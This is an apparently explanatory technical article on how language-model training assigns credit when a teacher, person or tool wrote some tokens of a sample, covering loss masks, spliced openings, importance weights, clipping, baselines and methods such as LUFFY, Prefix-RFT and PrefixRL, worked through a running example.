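# Learning from mixed-authorship text: what a language model learns when it wrote only some of the tokens

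## What mixed-authorship text is and how training uses it

In language model training, mixed-authorship text is text that the model wrote only part of. For example, a person might write the opening of an answer and let the model finish it, or a stronger model might take over after the model makes a mistake. The other author can also be a program, such as a calculator whose result is inserted into the middle of a solution. Developers train the model on the whole sample or on selected parts of it. What the model learns depends on which tokens count in the training update and how the method assigns credit among them.

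A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers call the model in training the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. To produce an answer, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The distribution depends only on the text, so a sentence that someone else inserted affects the next token exactly as it would if the policy had written it.

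### How training changes the policy

Models first learn language by next-token prediction. At each position in a large body of text, training raises the probability of the token that in fact came next, by maximising

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write this method and its successors in one common form. For each token, the update takes the change in parameters that would make the token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. In next-token prediction the coefficient is 1 for every token, whatever its quality.

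Supervised fine-tuning applies the same rule to chosen examples, each a prompt with an answer worth imitating. A loss mask, which is a list of zeros and ones, says which tokens contribute to the update. With $m_t$ for the mask, the quantity to minimise, which *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives in nearly this form, is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

with $m_t=1$ on the answer and $m_t=0$ on the rest. A masked token drops out as a target but stays in the text, and later predictions still depend on it. Training can therefore change how the policy responds to masked text, though it does not directly push the policy to produce that text.

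Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers, but no answer to copy. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, a checker gives each a reward $r$, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

The advantage then serves as the coefficient for every token of that answer, so a decisive step and a filler word receive equal credit. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its tokens get +0.75 and the tokens of each failed answer get −0.25. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang and colleagues note that when all answers in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. The rule assumes that tokens are on-policy, meaning sampled from the current policy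 or a very recent copy. For off-policy tokens, which come from some other source, the usual correction is a likelihood ratio, which is the current policy's probability of the token divided by the probability its author gave it.

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

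Here $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ is the worse one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually the policy from before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the reference. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the better answer and pushes down the probability of every token in the worse one. It applies the same coefficient to all of these tokens, and the coefficient is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

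### Own tokens, foreign tokens and the mask

Own tokens are sampled from the policy being trained. Foreign tokens are the tokens in a training sample that a teacher model, a person or a tool wrote. A teacher is the stronger model or person that supplies text or target probabilities. A spliced sample contains both own and foreign tokens. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses answers made entirely of foreign tokens, and reinforcement learning normally uses answers made entirely of own tokens, so spliced samples cover the range in between.

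Chat transcripts are an everyday example of text with several authors. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the online textbook *RLHF Book* explains that a chat template turns a conversation into a single token sequence, with markers around the system message (standing instructions), the user's messages and the assistant's. Developers mask the system and user text in the loss so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. In a long conversation, they can train on every assistant turn, or only on the last one with the earlier turns as context. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both choices within one model family. The variant that answers directly trains on every assistant turn. The variant that reasons first trains only on the final turn of each sample, including its reasoning, and the developers split each conversation into up to five samples so that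 successive turns each serve as the target.

This masking is easy to leave out by accident. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a standard fine-tuning tool, the trainer by default trains only on the answer when the data come as separate prompts and answers. When a conversation is stored as a plain list of messages, the developer has to switch on the assistant-only mask. In the forum post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, Sam Marks calls training on the whole transcript by far the most common mistake in the empirical alignment projects Marks sees. The post gives an anecdote about a customer-service model that made a crude sexual remark during a sales demonstration. The developer eventually found that a user had once typed the remark to the model. Marks expected the mistake mainly in research, not in ordinary commercial products.

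Larger experiments give some reason to doubt that zero is the right weight for a prompt. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the instruction as well as the answer. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) replaced the zeros and ones with weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models, from five base models and three datasets. The usual setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer, never gave the best average score. The best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The average relative gain over the usual setting was about 6.5 percent, but that figure compares the best of 35 settings with a single fixed one, so part of the gain may be noise. The gain was under 3 percent in more than half of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. These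 results weaken the idea that training on another author's words must do harm, but the usual setting remains a reasonable default.

Reversing the mask changes which speaker the model learns to imitate. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained a model to play the user by computing the loss only on the user's turns in real conversations between people and chatbots. The loss included the marker that ends each user turn, so the model also learned where a message should stop.

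### The forms of splice

Splices differ in where the text changes author. The table shows each form on the same task, multiplying 17 by 24, with foreign tokens in bold.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Foreign opening, own continuation | **Split 24 into 20 and 4.** 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408. |
| Own opening, foreign continuation | 17 × 20 = 340, plus 4 is 344. **No, the 4 needs multiplying by 17 too: 340 + 68 = 408.** |
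| Alternating tokens | 17 × 20 = **340** and 17 × 4 = 68, which **makes** 408. |
| Edited answer | The product is **408**. (The policy had written 418.) |
| Tool output inside an answer | multiply(17, 24) returns **408**, so the product is 408. |

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes foreign openings by cutting a correct solution short at several early points and attaching each piece to the problem. The policy writes the rest and gets a reward if the final answer is right, and a mask keeps the opening out of the update. Many of the openings come from the base model itself, sampled repeatedly until it solved the problem. These are hard to class as own or foreign, because the base model wrote them, but as the one success among perhaps hundreds of attempts, so they look little like what the policy usually writes. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) takes openings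 from solutions by people or other trusted sources and adds an instruction that tells the policy to build on them.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have the policy write the first part of each sample and a stronger model write the rest. The task is to repair software over many turns of reading files, running commands and editing code. The stronger model takes over at a random turn, up to the thirtieth, and isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one sample, the policy fails to find the bug in 29 turns, and the stronger model then finds it, writes and tests a patch, and solves the task. The researchers keep only samples that pass the software's tests, and they mask the policy's part. They therefore train on the foreign tokens and leave the own tokens as context, whereas Setlur and colleagues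 do the reverse, so the location of the switch alone doesn't show which part the policy learns to write.

The author can also change from one token to the next, as in some forms of distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher model's outputs or token probabilities. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), the student proposes each token, which is kept if it is among the teacher's 25 most probable. Otherwise, a token drawn from the teacher's distribution replaces it, and the student continues from there. The student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities at every position, whichever model wrote the token. *CoRD* (2026) instead ties the replacement rate to the distance between the student's distribution and a target distribution that leans towards the teacher by an adjustable amount.

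In agent transcripts, authorship can alternate by whole turns. In one procedure from *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), either the teacher's action or the policy's is chosen at random each turn to go into the transcript, but the training target is always the teacher's action. When the policy's action is chosen, its own tokens become context for later turns, while it is trained to write the teacher's tokens at that turn.

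Edited answers usually enter training through preference pairs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and letting it revise. This gave some prompts three ranked answers, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Only the hand-edited answers contain tokens the model didn't write, though a person also guided the model's revisions.

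Tool output is the most routine splice, because it appears whenever an agent searches or runs code. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes an agent that queries databases, with a mask of zeros over everything the database returns. Without the mask, training would teach the policy to predict rows of data, when the aim is to teach it what to look up. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports that when a model was trained with several tools and no such mask, the reward quickly fell to −1 and stayed there. This result comes from a single comparison on a small model and conflicts with earlier findings on training with one tool.

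A tool's tokens and a teacher's opening may look alike in a training sample. But when the model goes into use, the database and the user will still supply their parts of the text, while the teacher will no longer supply the opening.

### Why developers splice

The most common reason is a problem that the policy never solves. When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so reinforcement learning makes no progress on the problem however long it runs. Qu and colleagues gave a model of 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Some of these failures occurred because each attempt was limited to about 16,000 tokens, which cut off long solutions. For their own experiments they therefore allowed up to 32,000 tokens, and called a problem hard only if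 pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, stayed near zero for a large $k$. A stronger model would have different hard problems, but the update on them would be zero for the same reason.

Splicing also exposes the policy to its own mistakes. A policy trained only on a teacher's work sees only the situations a teacher gets into. When it makes an error in use, it can end up in a situation the training data never covered, where it tends to make further errors. Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift in software agents and found that it grew over the course of a task. Having the teacher correct the policy's mistakes produces examples of recovery that a competent teacher working alone would seldom provide.

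Human writing is also expensive. Reasoning models produce very long working, full of checks and reversals, and Qu and colleagues judge it prohibitively expensive to have people write such text. Short worked solutions are easier to find but are poor examples to imitate. The first few lines of one may still be enough to get the policy started. Developers save on human writing in a related way when they prefill an answer, choosing its opening words and letting the model write the rest of a supervised example.

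### A running example

Suppose a task has two openings, A and B. The policy picks A with probability 0.001 and then succeeds half the time. Otherwise it picks B and always fails. Its success rate is $0.001\times 0.5=0.0005$, or one success in 2,000 attempts. A teacher always opens with A.

When the policy makes a group of eight attempts alone, all eight fail 99.6 percent of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from the group. If the teacher writes A and the policy continues, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and more than 99 percent of groups contain both a success and a failure. Real tasks spread the choice over many tokens, but the pattern is realistic. Setlur and colleagues lengthened the opening on five hard problems and found that accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key step, such as the lemma that the solution needs, and then jumped.

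This raises three questions: how training treats the policy's own tokens, which follow an opening it would almost never have chosen; how it treats the foreign tokens, which it may mask, imitate or reward along with the rest; and what the policy does when it must write the opening itself. To illustrate the third, suppose training with the teacher's A makes the continuation perfect, raising the assisted success rate from 0.5 to 1. If the policy still picks A only once in a thousand attempts, its unassisted success rate is 0.001.

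## The mathematics of credit when some tokens came from another author

In the running example, the success rate rises from one in 2,000 to one in two when a teacher opens every attempt with A. But the usual update assumes that the policy wrote the whole attempt, which is no longer true. An exact correction exists, but it becomes too erratic to use over a long stretch of the teacher's tokens. Training methods therefore rely on shortcuts, which range from ignoring the teacher's tokens to imitating them at full strength. The choice of shortcut strongly affects whether the policy learns to write A by itself.

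### The exact correction

Write $F$ for the positions in a spliced sample that a foreign author filled and $O$ for the positions that the policy filled. If $\mu$ is the foreign author's distribution over the next token and $\pi$ is the policy's, the probability of the whole sample $y$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$q(y\mid x)=\prod_{t\in F}\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\prod_{t\in O}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Working alone, the policy would write the same text with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, which has $\pi$ in every factor. Dividing that by $q$ cancels the own tokens and leaves a product of likelihood ratios over the foreign ones:

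$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t\in F}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The cancellation requires that the model's own tokens come from the current policy and that the rule for switching authors depend only on the text so far.

Multiplying each sample's update by $w(y)$ makes the average update the same as in unaided training. With $R(y)$ for the reward and $\nabla$ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest,

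$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y q\,\frac{\pi}{q}\,R\,\nabla\log\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the policy's unaided success rate. The identity holds as long as every text that the policy could write and earn a reward for has some chance of appearing in the spliced samples.

In the running example the teacher always writes A, so $\mu(A)=1$ and the weight is $0.001/1=0.001$. Half of the assisted attempts succeed, and each success pushes the policy towards A with strength 0.001, so the average push is 0.0005. Unaided training has the same average, because one attempt in 2,000 succeeds and pushes with strength 1. The teacher's help therefore makes the corrected push steadier but no larger on average, since eight attempts nearly always include a success with help and almost never do without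 it.

Setlur and colleagues keep a trace from their base model only if it succeeds. The kept trace follows that model's distribution conditioned on success, so its exact weight is the ordinary ratio times the base model's success rate. They estimate that rate as one divided by the number of attempts it took to get a success.

The correction also applies to the policy's own tokens. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) proves that the exact weight for the token at position $t$ is the product of all ratios up to and including that position. The proof concerns text from an older copy of the policy, but the algebra is the same for a teacher. Everything the policy writes after the teacher's A should therefore carry the weight 0.001, because improving the continuation helps unaided success only when the policy writes A itself. A method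 that trains the continuation at full weight instead maximises success from the teacher's opening.

### Why the exact weight fails

Small disagreements between two authors compound over many tokens. If a hundred foreign tokens each have a ratio of 0.9, their weight is $0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$, and if each ratio is 1.1, the weight is about 14,000. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* warns of the same exponential growth or shrinkage with length.

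A simple example shows how quickly the variance grows with length. Suppose the teacher chooses evenly between two tokens at every position, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The ratio is then 0.8 or 1.2, with an average of 1 and an average square of 1.04. Over $n$ independent positions, the weight still averages 1, but its variance is $1.04^n-1$, which is about 50 for 100 tokens and about $10^{17}$ for 1,000. A typical text of 1,000 tokens has a weight of around one billionth, and the average stays at 1 only because of a few enormous weights that are too rare to appear in any practical batch. Lei and colleagues note that texts in reasoning training often run past 10,000 tokens.

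Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked what could replace the product. They considered updates on text from a fixed outside source that multiply each sample's advantage by some weight, and required that training leave the best policy alone once it has been reached. If the objective is reward alone, only weights proportional to the full product meet this requirement. The alternative is to add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which changes the reward of an answer to

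$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For the policy that maximises this penalised objective, the expression has the same value for every answer the reference model can produce. If one answer had a higher value, moving probability towards it would improve the objective. Subtracting the common value as a baseline makes every advantage zero, so the update is zero at this policy whoever wrote the answers, and computing it doesn't require author probabilities.

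This condition applies to the end of training and doesn't specify how training gets there. For a method of this kind, Cao and colleagues also bound the shortfall after a finite amount of data, but only if the data cover what every policy in the class might write. Data from a teacher who always opens with A don't meet that requirement.

Most methods keep only the current token's ratio and drop the ratios before it. Lei and colleagues tested this by training on text that was two steps out of date. The reward under GRPO was much lower than with fresh text and fluctuated widely. Another method, CISPO, collapsed even with fresh text, so the missing ratios can't be the only source of instability. Lei and colleagues propose multiplying each token's ratio by the smallest ratio that came before it. This avoids the extreme values that a product of many ratios can reach, but it would scale down everything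 after the teacher's A by a factor of 1,000. That is sensible for stale text, but not when a developer inserts an unlikely opening in order to train what follows.

### What the shortcuts do to a rare foreign token

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-coefficient-per-token description of training to spliced samples, with separate coefficients for the policy's own tokens and foreign ones. Its method, Prefix-RFT, treats a teacher's opening as if the policy had written it. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LUFFY, which adds complete foreign answers to the group and reshapes their likelihood ratios. The table compares the coefficients for a foreign token to which the policy gives probability $p$, in a sample with an advantage of 1.

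| Treatment of the foreign token | Coefficient | Value at $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 |
| Plain imitation | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio, author's probability set to 1 | $p$ | 0.001 |
| LUFFY's shaped ratio | $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$ | 0.0098 |
| Treated as the policy's own | $p/p_{\text{old}}$ | 1 at first, 0 above $p=0.0012$ |

The effect of a coefficient depends on how the model computes probabilities. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. If the model gave the written token probability $p$, an update with coefficient $c$ raises that token's logit in proportion to $c(1-p)$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to $c$ times that token's probability. With a coefficient of 1, $c(1-p)$ is 0.999 for a foreign token of probability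 0.001 and 0.05 for a token that the policy wrote with probability 0.95. This is why Huang and colleagues warn that the gradients from a teacher's text can swamp those from the policy's own attempts.

Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1 for every token it wrote, because computing the real probabilities takes a lot of computation and the two models may divide text into different tokens. This value is exact if the teacher would always have written that token. If the teacher would have written it only a fifth of the time, the ratio of the policy's probability to the teacher's comes out at a fifth of its true value. In both cases the coefficient equals the policy's own probability, so training mostly strengthens foreign tokens that the policy already tends to write. Yan and colleagues found that the policy neglected the unfamiliar tokens and that its entropy, the spread of its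 next-token probabilities, fell much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

**Shaping.** To counter this, LUFFY replaces the ratio $p$ with

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.1$$

Differentiating $f$ gives the coefficient $f'(p)\,p=\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$. This is almost ten times the unshaped ratio at $p=0.001$, equal to it at about $p=0.22$, and smaller above that. At $p=0.001$, it is still a hundred times smaller than the coefficient for imitation.

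The weakness has a cumulative cost, because a rare token gets a small push for as long as it stays rare. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the advantage stays at 1, and training takes small plain gradient steps. The time needed to raise the foreign token from 0.001 to 0.5 is then proportional to

$$\int_{0.001}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{c(p)\,p\,(1-p)^2}$$

where $c(p)$ is the coefficient. The integral is about 8 for imitation, 127 for the shaped ratio and 1,013 for the unshaped one. Shaping therefore makes the process eight times faster, though it remains 16 times slower than imitation. Optimisers that rescale their steps would change these figures.

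Yan and colleagues also prove that the version with plain ratios converges to a stationary point, a policy where the gradient is zero. This is weak reassurance when the opening is rare, because the untrained policy is already almost stationary. In the running example, the gradient of unaided success with respect to A's logit starts at only about 0.0005. The proof also assumes that clipping keeps the weights between two positive limits, but the implementation doesn't clip foreign tokens. If it did, most ratios would be far below the lower limit because the author's probability is set to 1, and clipping would block decreases in probability but allow increases.

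Prefix-RFT treats the teacher's tokens as the policy's own. The denominator of the ratio is the probability that the policy gave the token at the start of the training round, so the ratio begins at 1 and the coefficient is the advantage of the whole sample. This amounts to imitation weighted by outcome. If a teacher's opening leads to success, training makes its tokens more likely, with the same push per token as a supervised example. If it leads to relative failure, training makes them less likely.

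Clipping then limits how far the push can go. The usual rule removes a token's gradient once its ratio has risen above 1.2 in a sample with a positive advantage. For a token that starts at 0.001, that happens at 0.0012. *DAPO* makes the same point about rare own tokens: one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the nominal limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is no limit at all. If every round gained the full 20 percent, the number of rounds $n$ needed to reach 0.5 would satisfy

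$$0.001\times1.2^{n}=0.5,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 500}{\ln 1.2}\approx 34$$

A problem may come up only once in each pass through the training data, and some of its assisted attempts will fail, so 34 rounds could take a long time. Fewer may be enough, because the rule acts only on a ratio that has already passed the limit, so a single large step can overshoot it. Updates on other text can also raise the token's probability. *DAPO* (2025) raises the upper limit to leave more room for unlikely tokens, and *DCPO* (2025) widens the permitted range as a token becomes rarer. Both were designed for tokens that the policy sampled itself.

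A further safeguard in Prefix-RFT, which matters more for the running example, is to train only on the positions in the teacher's opening where the policy's entropy is highest. Huang and colleagues explain that at low-entropy positions the policy often strongly favors either the teacher's token or a different one, and that training on the second kind overwrites the policy abruptly. In the running example, A is at a position of the second kind. A policy that gives B a probability of 0.999 has an entropy of about 0.008 there, compared with 0.69 for an even choice, so the filter would probably remove the one token the policy most needs to learn. Real openings spread their strategy over many tokens, some of which may survive the filter.

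### Baselines

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward is harmless when the policy wrote the token. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the baseline's contribution is

$$b\sum_a \pi(a)\nabla\log\pi(a)=b\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this proof and adds that the choice of baseline affects only the variance. When a foreign author chose the token and the update has no correcting ratio, the average becomes

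$$b\sum_a \mu(a)\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The sum is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the author's text, and it is generally nonzero unless the policy already matches the author. Subtracting $b$ from the reward therefore subtracts $b$ times that gradient from the update.

In the running example, assisted attempts earn an average reward of 0.5, so the net push on an unmasked A is proportional to $0.5-b$. With a baseline of 0.7, training would make the policy avoid the only opening that ever works. If all eight attempts in a group begin with the teacher's A and the baseline is their average reward, the advantages sum to zero. At the start of a round, when every ratio is 1, the pushes on A then cancel, so leaving it unmasked has no effect.

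Mixed groups avoid the cancellation. Yan and colleagues put one foreign answer in a group with seven of the policy's own, and Huang and colleagues likewise replace one ordinary attempt with one that has a teacher's opening. In a group of eight, the advantage of the sample with foreign tokens is

$$A_{\text{foreign}}=\tfrac{7}{8}\left(R_{\text{foreign}}-\bar R_{\text{own}}\right)$$

where $\bar R_{\text{own}}$ is the average reward of the other seven. The baseline now compares the teacher's opening with whatever the policy does by itself. For an opening that leads to success half the time, the average push starts at about 0.44 and falls to zero once the policy does equally well alone. Own tokens are affected too. If the foreign sample is the only success, each of the seven failures gets an advantage of −1/8 instead of zero, so a group that would have taught the policy nothing now pushes it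 away from its own attempts.

According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), exact weights would keep the average gradient the same for any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer, given the prompt. This holds only if the teacher can write every answer that the model can. If the teacher never writes B, the weighted push on A is $0.001\times(0.5-b)$, which still depends on $b$.

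Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use this dependence by treating the baseline as a setting that the developer can choose. They use no ratios. A very low baseline makes the update resemble supervised fine-tuning, because every sample then has a large positive advantage. Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy improves when the baseline is below the expected reward, which is 0.5 in the running example. They conclude that training on another author's text should put more weight on successes than on failures. Cao and colleagues interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, the principle in reinforcement learning from fixed data that a policy should be cautious where it has little data.

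The effect remains when the ratios are clipped. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which truncates the ratios, a negative baseline discourages the policy from giving a text much more probability than its author did, and a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic.

### Negative advantages on tokens the policy almost never writes

A foreign token gets a negative advantage when the attempt containing it fails and others in the group succeed. This is rare at first in the running example, because the unaided attempts hardly ever succeed. It is more likely on easier problems, or when a teacher's opening leads the policy into a method it can't carry out.

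The table adds a third opening, C, that nobody has tried. It shows each opening's probability before and after a single update that penalises either A or B, with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1.

| Opening | Before | After penalising A | After penalising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9900 | 0.9965 | 0.9898 |
| C | 0.0090 | 0.0034 | 0.0092 |
| A | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Penalising B, which the policy writes nearly every time, changes little, but penalising A cuts the probability of the untried opening C by more than half and makes the policy even more certain of B. A negative update on A lowers A's logit by 0.999 and raises every other logit in proportion to that opening's current probability, so B's rises by 0.99 and C's by 0.009. C's probability then falls because the softmax divides by a larger total.

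Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the penalised token's probability always falls and the most likely remaining token's probability always rises. The effect is generally stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised token is already unlikely. They developed the analysis to explain why preference training can lower the probabilities of both the better and the worse answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on that work, notes that GRPO also uses negative gradients. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning, where it concentrates probability on tokens that already dominate.

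Ordinary reinforcement learning offers some protection because a policy seldom samples unlikely tokens, but a teacher can insert one in every group. If the method treats that token as the policy's own, clipping removes the negative gradient once the token's probability has fallen by 20 percent, although one large step can still lower it further. LUFFY's small coefficient for rare tokens also weakens the effect, whereas plain outcome-weighted imitation has no such protection.

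These results describe a single update. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions that positive and negative updates can interact over a whole run, so a one-step analysis may give a wrong idea of the final result. Ren and Sutherland also expect more complicated behaviour when both kinds of update act on long texts. The calculation is a good reason to be careful with failed samples that contain rare foreign tokens, but we can't use it to predict how much harm they will do.

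### The running example with separate parameters

Masking the opening, A, avoids all of these difficulties because the loss then has no term for the teacher's tokens. The policy wrote everything after A, so the ordinary update is exact for the objective of succeeding from that opening. The remaining question is whether success after the teacher's A helps a policy that has to write A itself.

Suppose the policy is a table with a separate row of parameters for each possible text so far. Training on the continuation then changes only the rows for texts that begin with A. The probability of opening with A is stored in the row for the bare prompt and stays at 0.001, so even a perfect continuation raises unaided success from 0.0005 to at most 0.001.

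Adding some unaided attempts to the training would eventually raise the chance of opening with A, because the policy would occasionally write A itself and earn a reward for it. The better continuation would increase the share of groups of eight unaided attempts that contain such a success, but only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

Real networks use the same parameters in every context, and Ren and Sutherland give a formula for the consequences. To a first approximation, an update in context $u$ changes the log-probabilities in another context $o$ by

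$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(o)\,\mathcal{K}(o,u)\,\mathcal{G}(u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in context $u$, and $\mathcal{A}(o)$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The matrix $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ measures how far the two contexts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If each context has its own parameters, $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ is zero whenever $o$ and $u$ differ. In a network it usually isn't zero, so training the model to continue from A can change the probability that it writes A, though the formula alone doesn't guarantee an increase.

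Experimental results can be compared with the limit of 0.001. Setlur and colleagues use the term "stitching" for the separate-parameters account, in which the policy gets better at finishing from certain points and benefits only when it happens to reach them. They report that masked training also changed what their models wrote from the bare problem, which can happen only if parameters are shared.

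### What the PrefixRL theorems guarantee

PrefixRL, the method of Setlur and colleagues, adds the original problems to the ones with masked openings. Its objective is the total expected reward over both sets:

$$J_{\text{pre}}(\pi)=\sum_{\text{problems with openings}}\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]+\sum_{\text{original problems}}\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$$

According to the consistency theorem, any policy that maximises this total also maximises unaided success on the original problems. The theorem holds if every opening comes from a trace that ends in a correct answer and the network can represent a policy that writes all of these traces with certainty.

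With $M$ assisted problems and $N$ original ones, each worth at most 1, no policy can score more than $M+N$. The policy that writes the correct traces reaches this score, since it solves every original problem and completes every opening. Any other policy that maximises the score must also reach $M+N$, which requires solving every original problem.

The theorem describes the best possible policy but doesn't show that training will find it. In the running example, a policy that opens with A once in a thousand attempts and always succeeds after A scores 1.001 out of a possible 2, so it isn't optimal. If the original problem is removed from training, the same policy scores 1 out of 1 and is optimal, even though it almost always fails unaided. The guarantee therefore depends on the unassisted problems, where the policy rarely gets any reward.

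If no policy in the class can write the traces, the two parts of the objective may conflict. Suppose a small network can represent only two policies. The first solves 60 percent of the original problems and 20 percent of the assisted ones, while the second solves 50 percent and 100 percent. With three assisted copies of each problem, the ratio that Setlur and colleagues use, the policies score 1.2 and 3.5 per original problem, so training to the optimum would select the second, which does worse without assistance. A large network can probably memorise one trace per problem, so it is plausible to assume that the class in their experiments contains a policy that can write the traces, but they acknowledge that elaborate search procedures can produce traces that the network couldn't represent.

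Incorrect traces break the proof in another way, because the maximum score may no longer be attainable. This would do no harm if the policy had separate parameters for openings and continuations, since it could learn the best continuation of a bad opening without changing how it opens. A network with limited capacity might have to compromise between the two. The assumption also concerns only the final answer, so a trace that reaches the correct answer by luck through faulty reasoning satisfies it.

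A further theorem concerns the amount of training. After $T$ updates with $N$ samples each (no longer the number of problems), the shortfall from the best achievable success rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\mu$ is the policy that writes the traces, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions, which estimate the chance of success after each possible token. The KL divergence measures how unlikely the traces are under the base model. If the base model produced them within $R$ attempts per problem, Setlur and colleagues estimate this term to be on the order of $\log R$, so a success rate of one in 2,000 gives about 7.6. That estimate treats $\mu$ as the base model conditioned on success. But the assumption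 describes a single fixed trace, whose divergence is its total negative log-probability, which grows with length unless averaged over the tokens.

The algorithm in this theorem also differs from Setlur and colleagues' masked training. At a randomly chosen point in a correct trace, it takes the trace's next token half of the time and the policy's choice otherwise. The policy then finishes the attempt, and the algorithm uses the outcomes to estimate the value $Q(a)$ of each next token $a$. The update multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\eta Q(a)}$ and rescales. In the running example, A would have a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0, so with $\eta=1$ the odds of A would grow by 65 percent per round and become even after about 14 rounds. The algorithm works even with separate parameters because it repeatedly tries A from the bare prompt and credits it with the result, whereas masked training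 credits A only when the policy writes it on its own.

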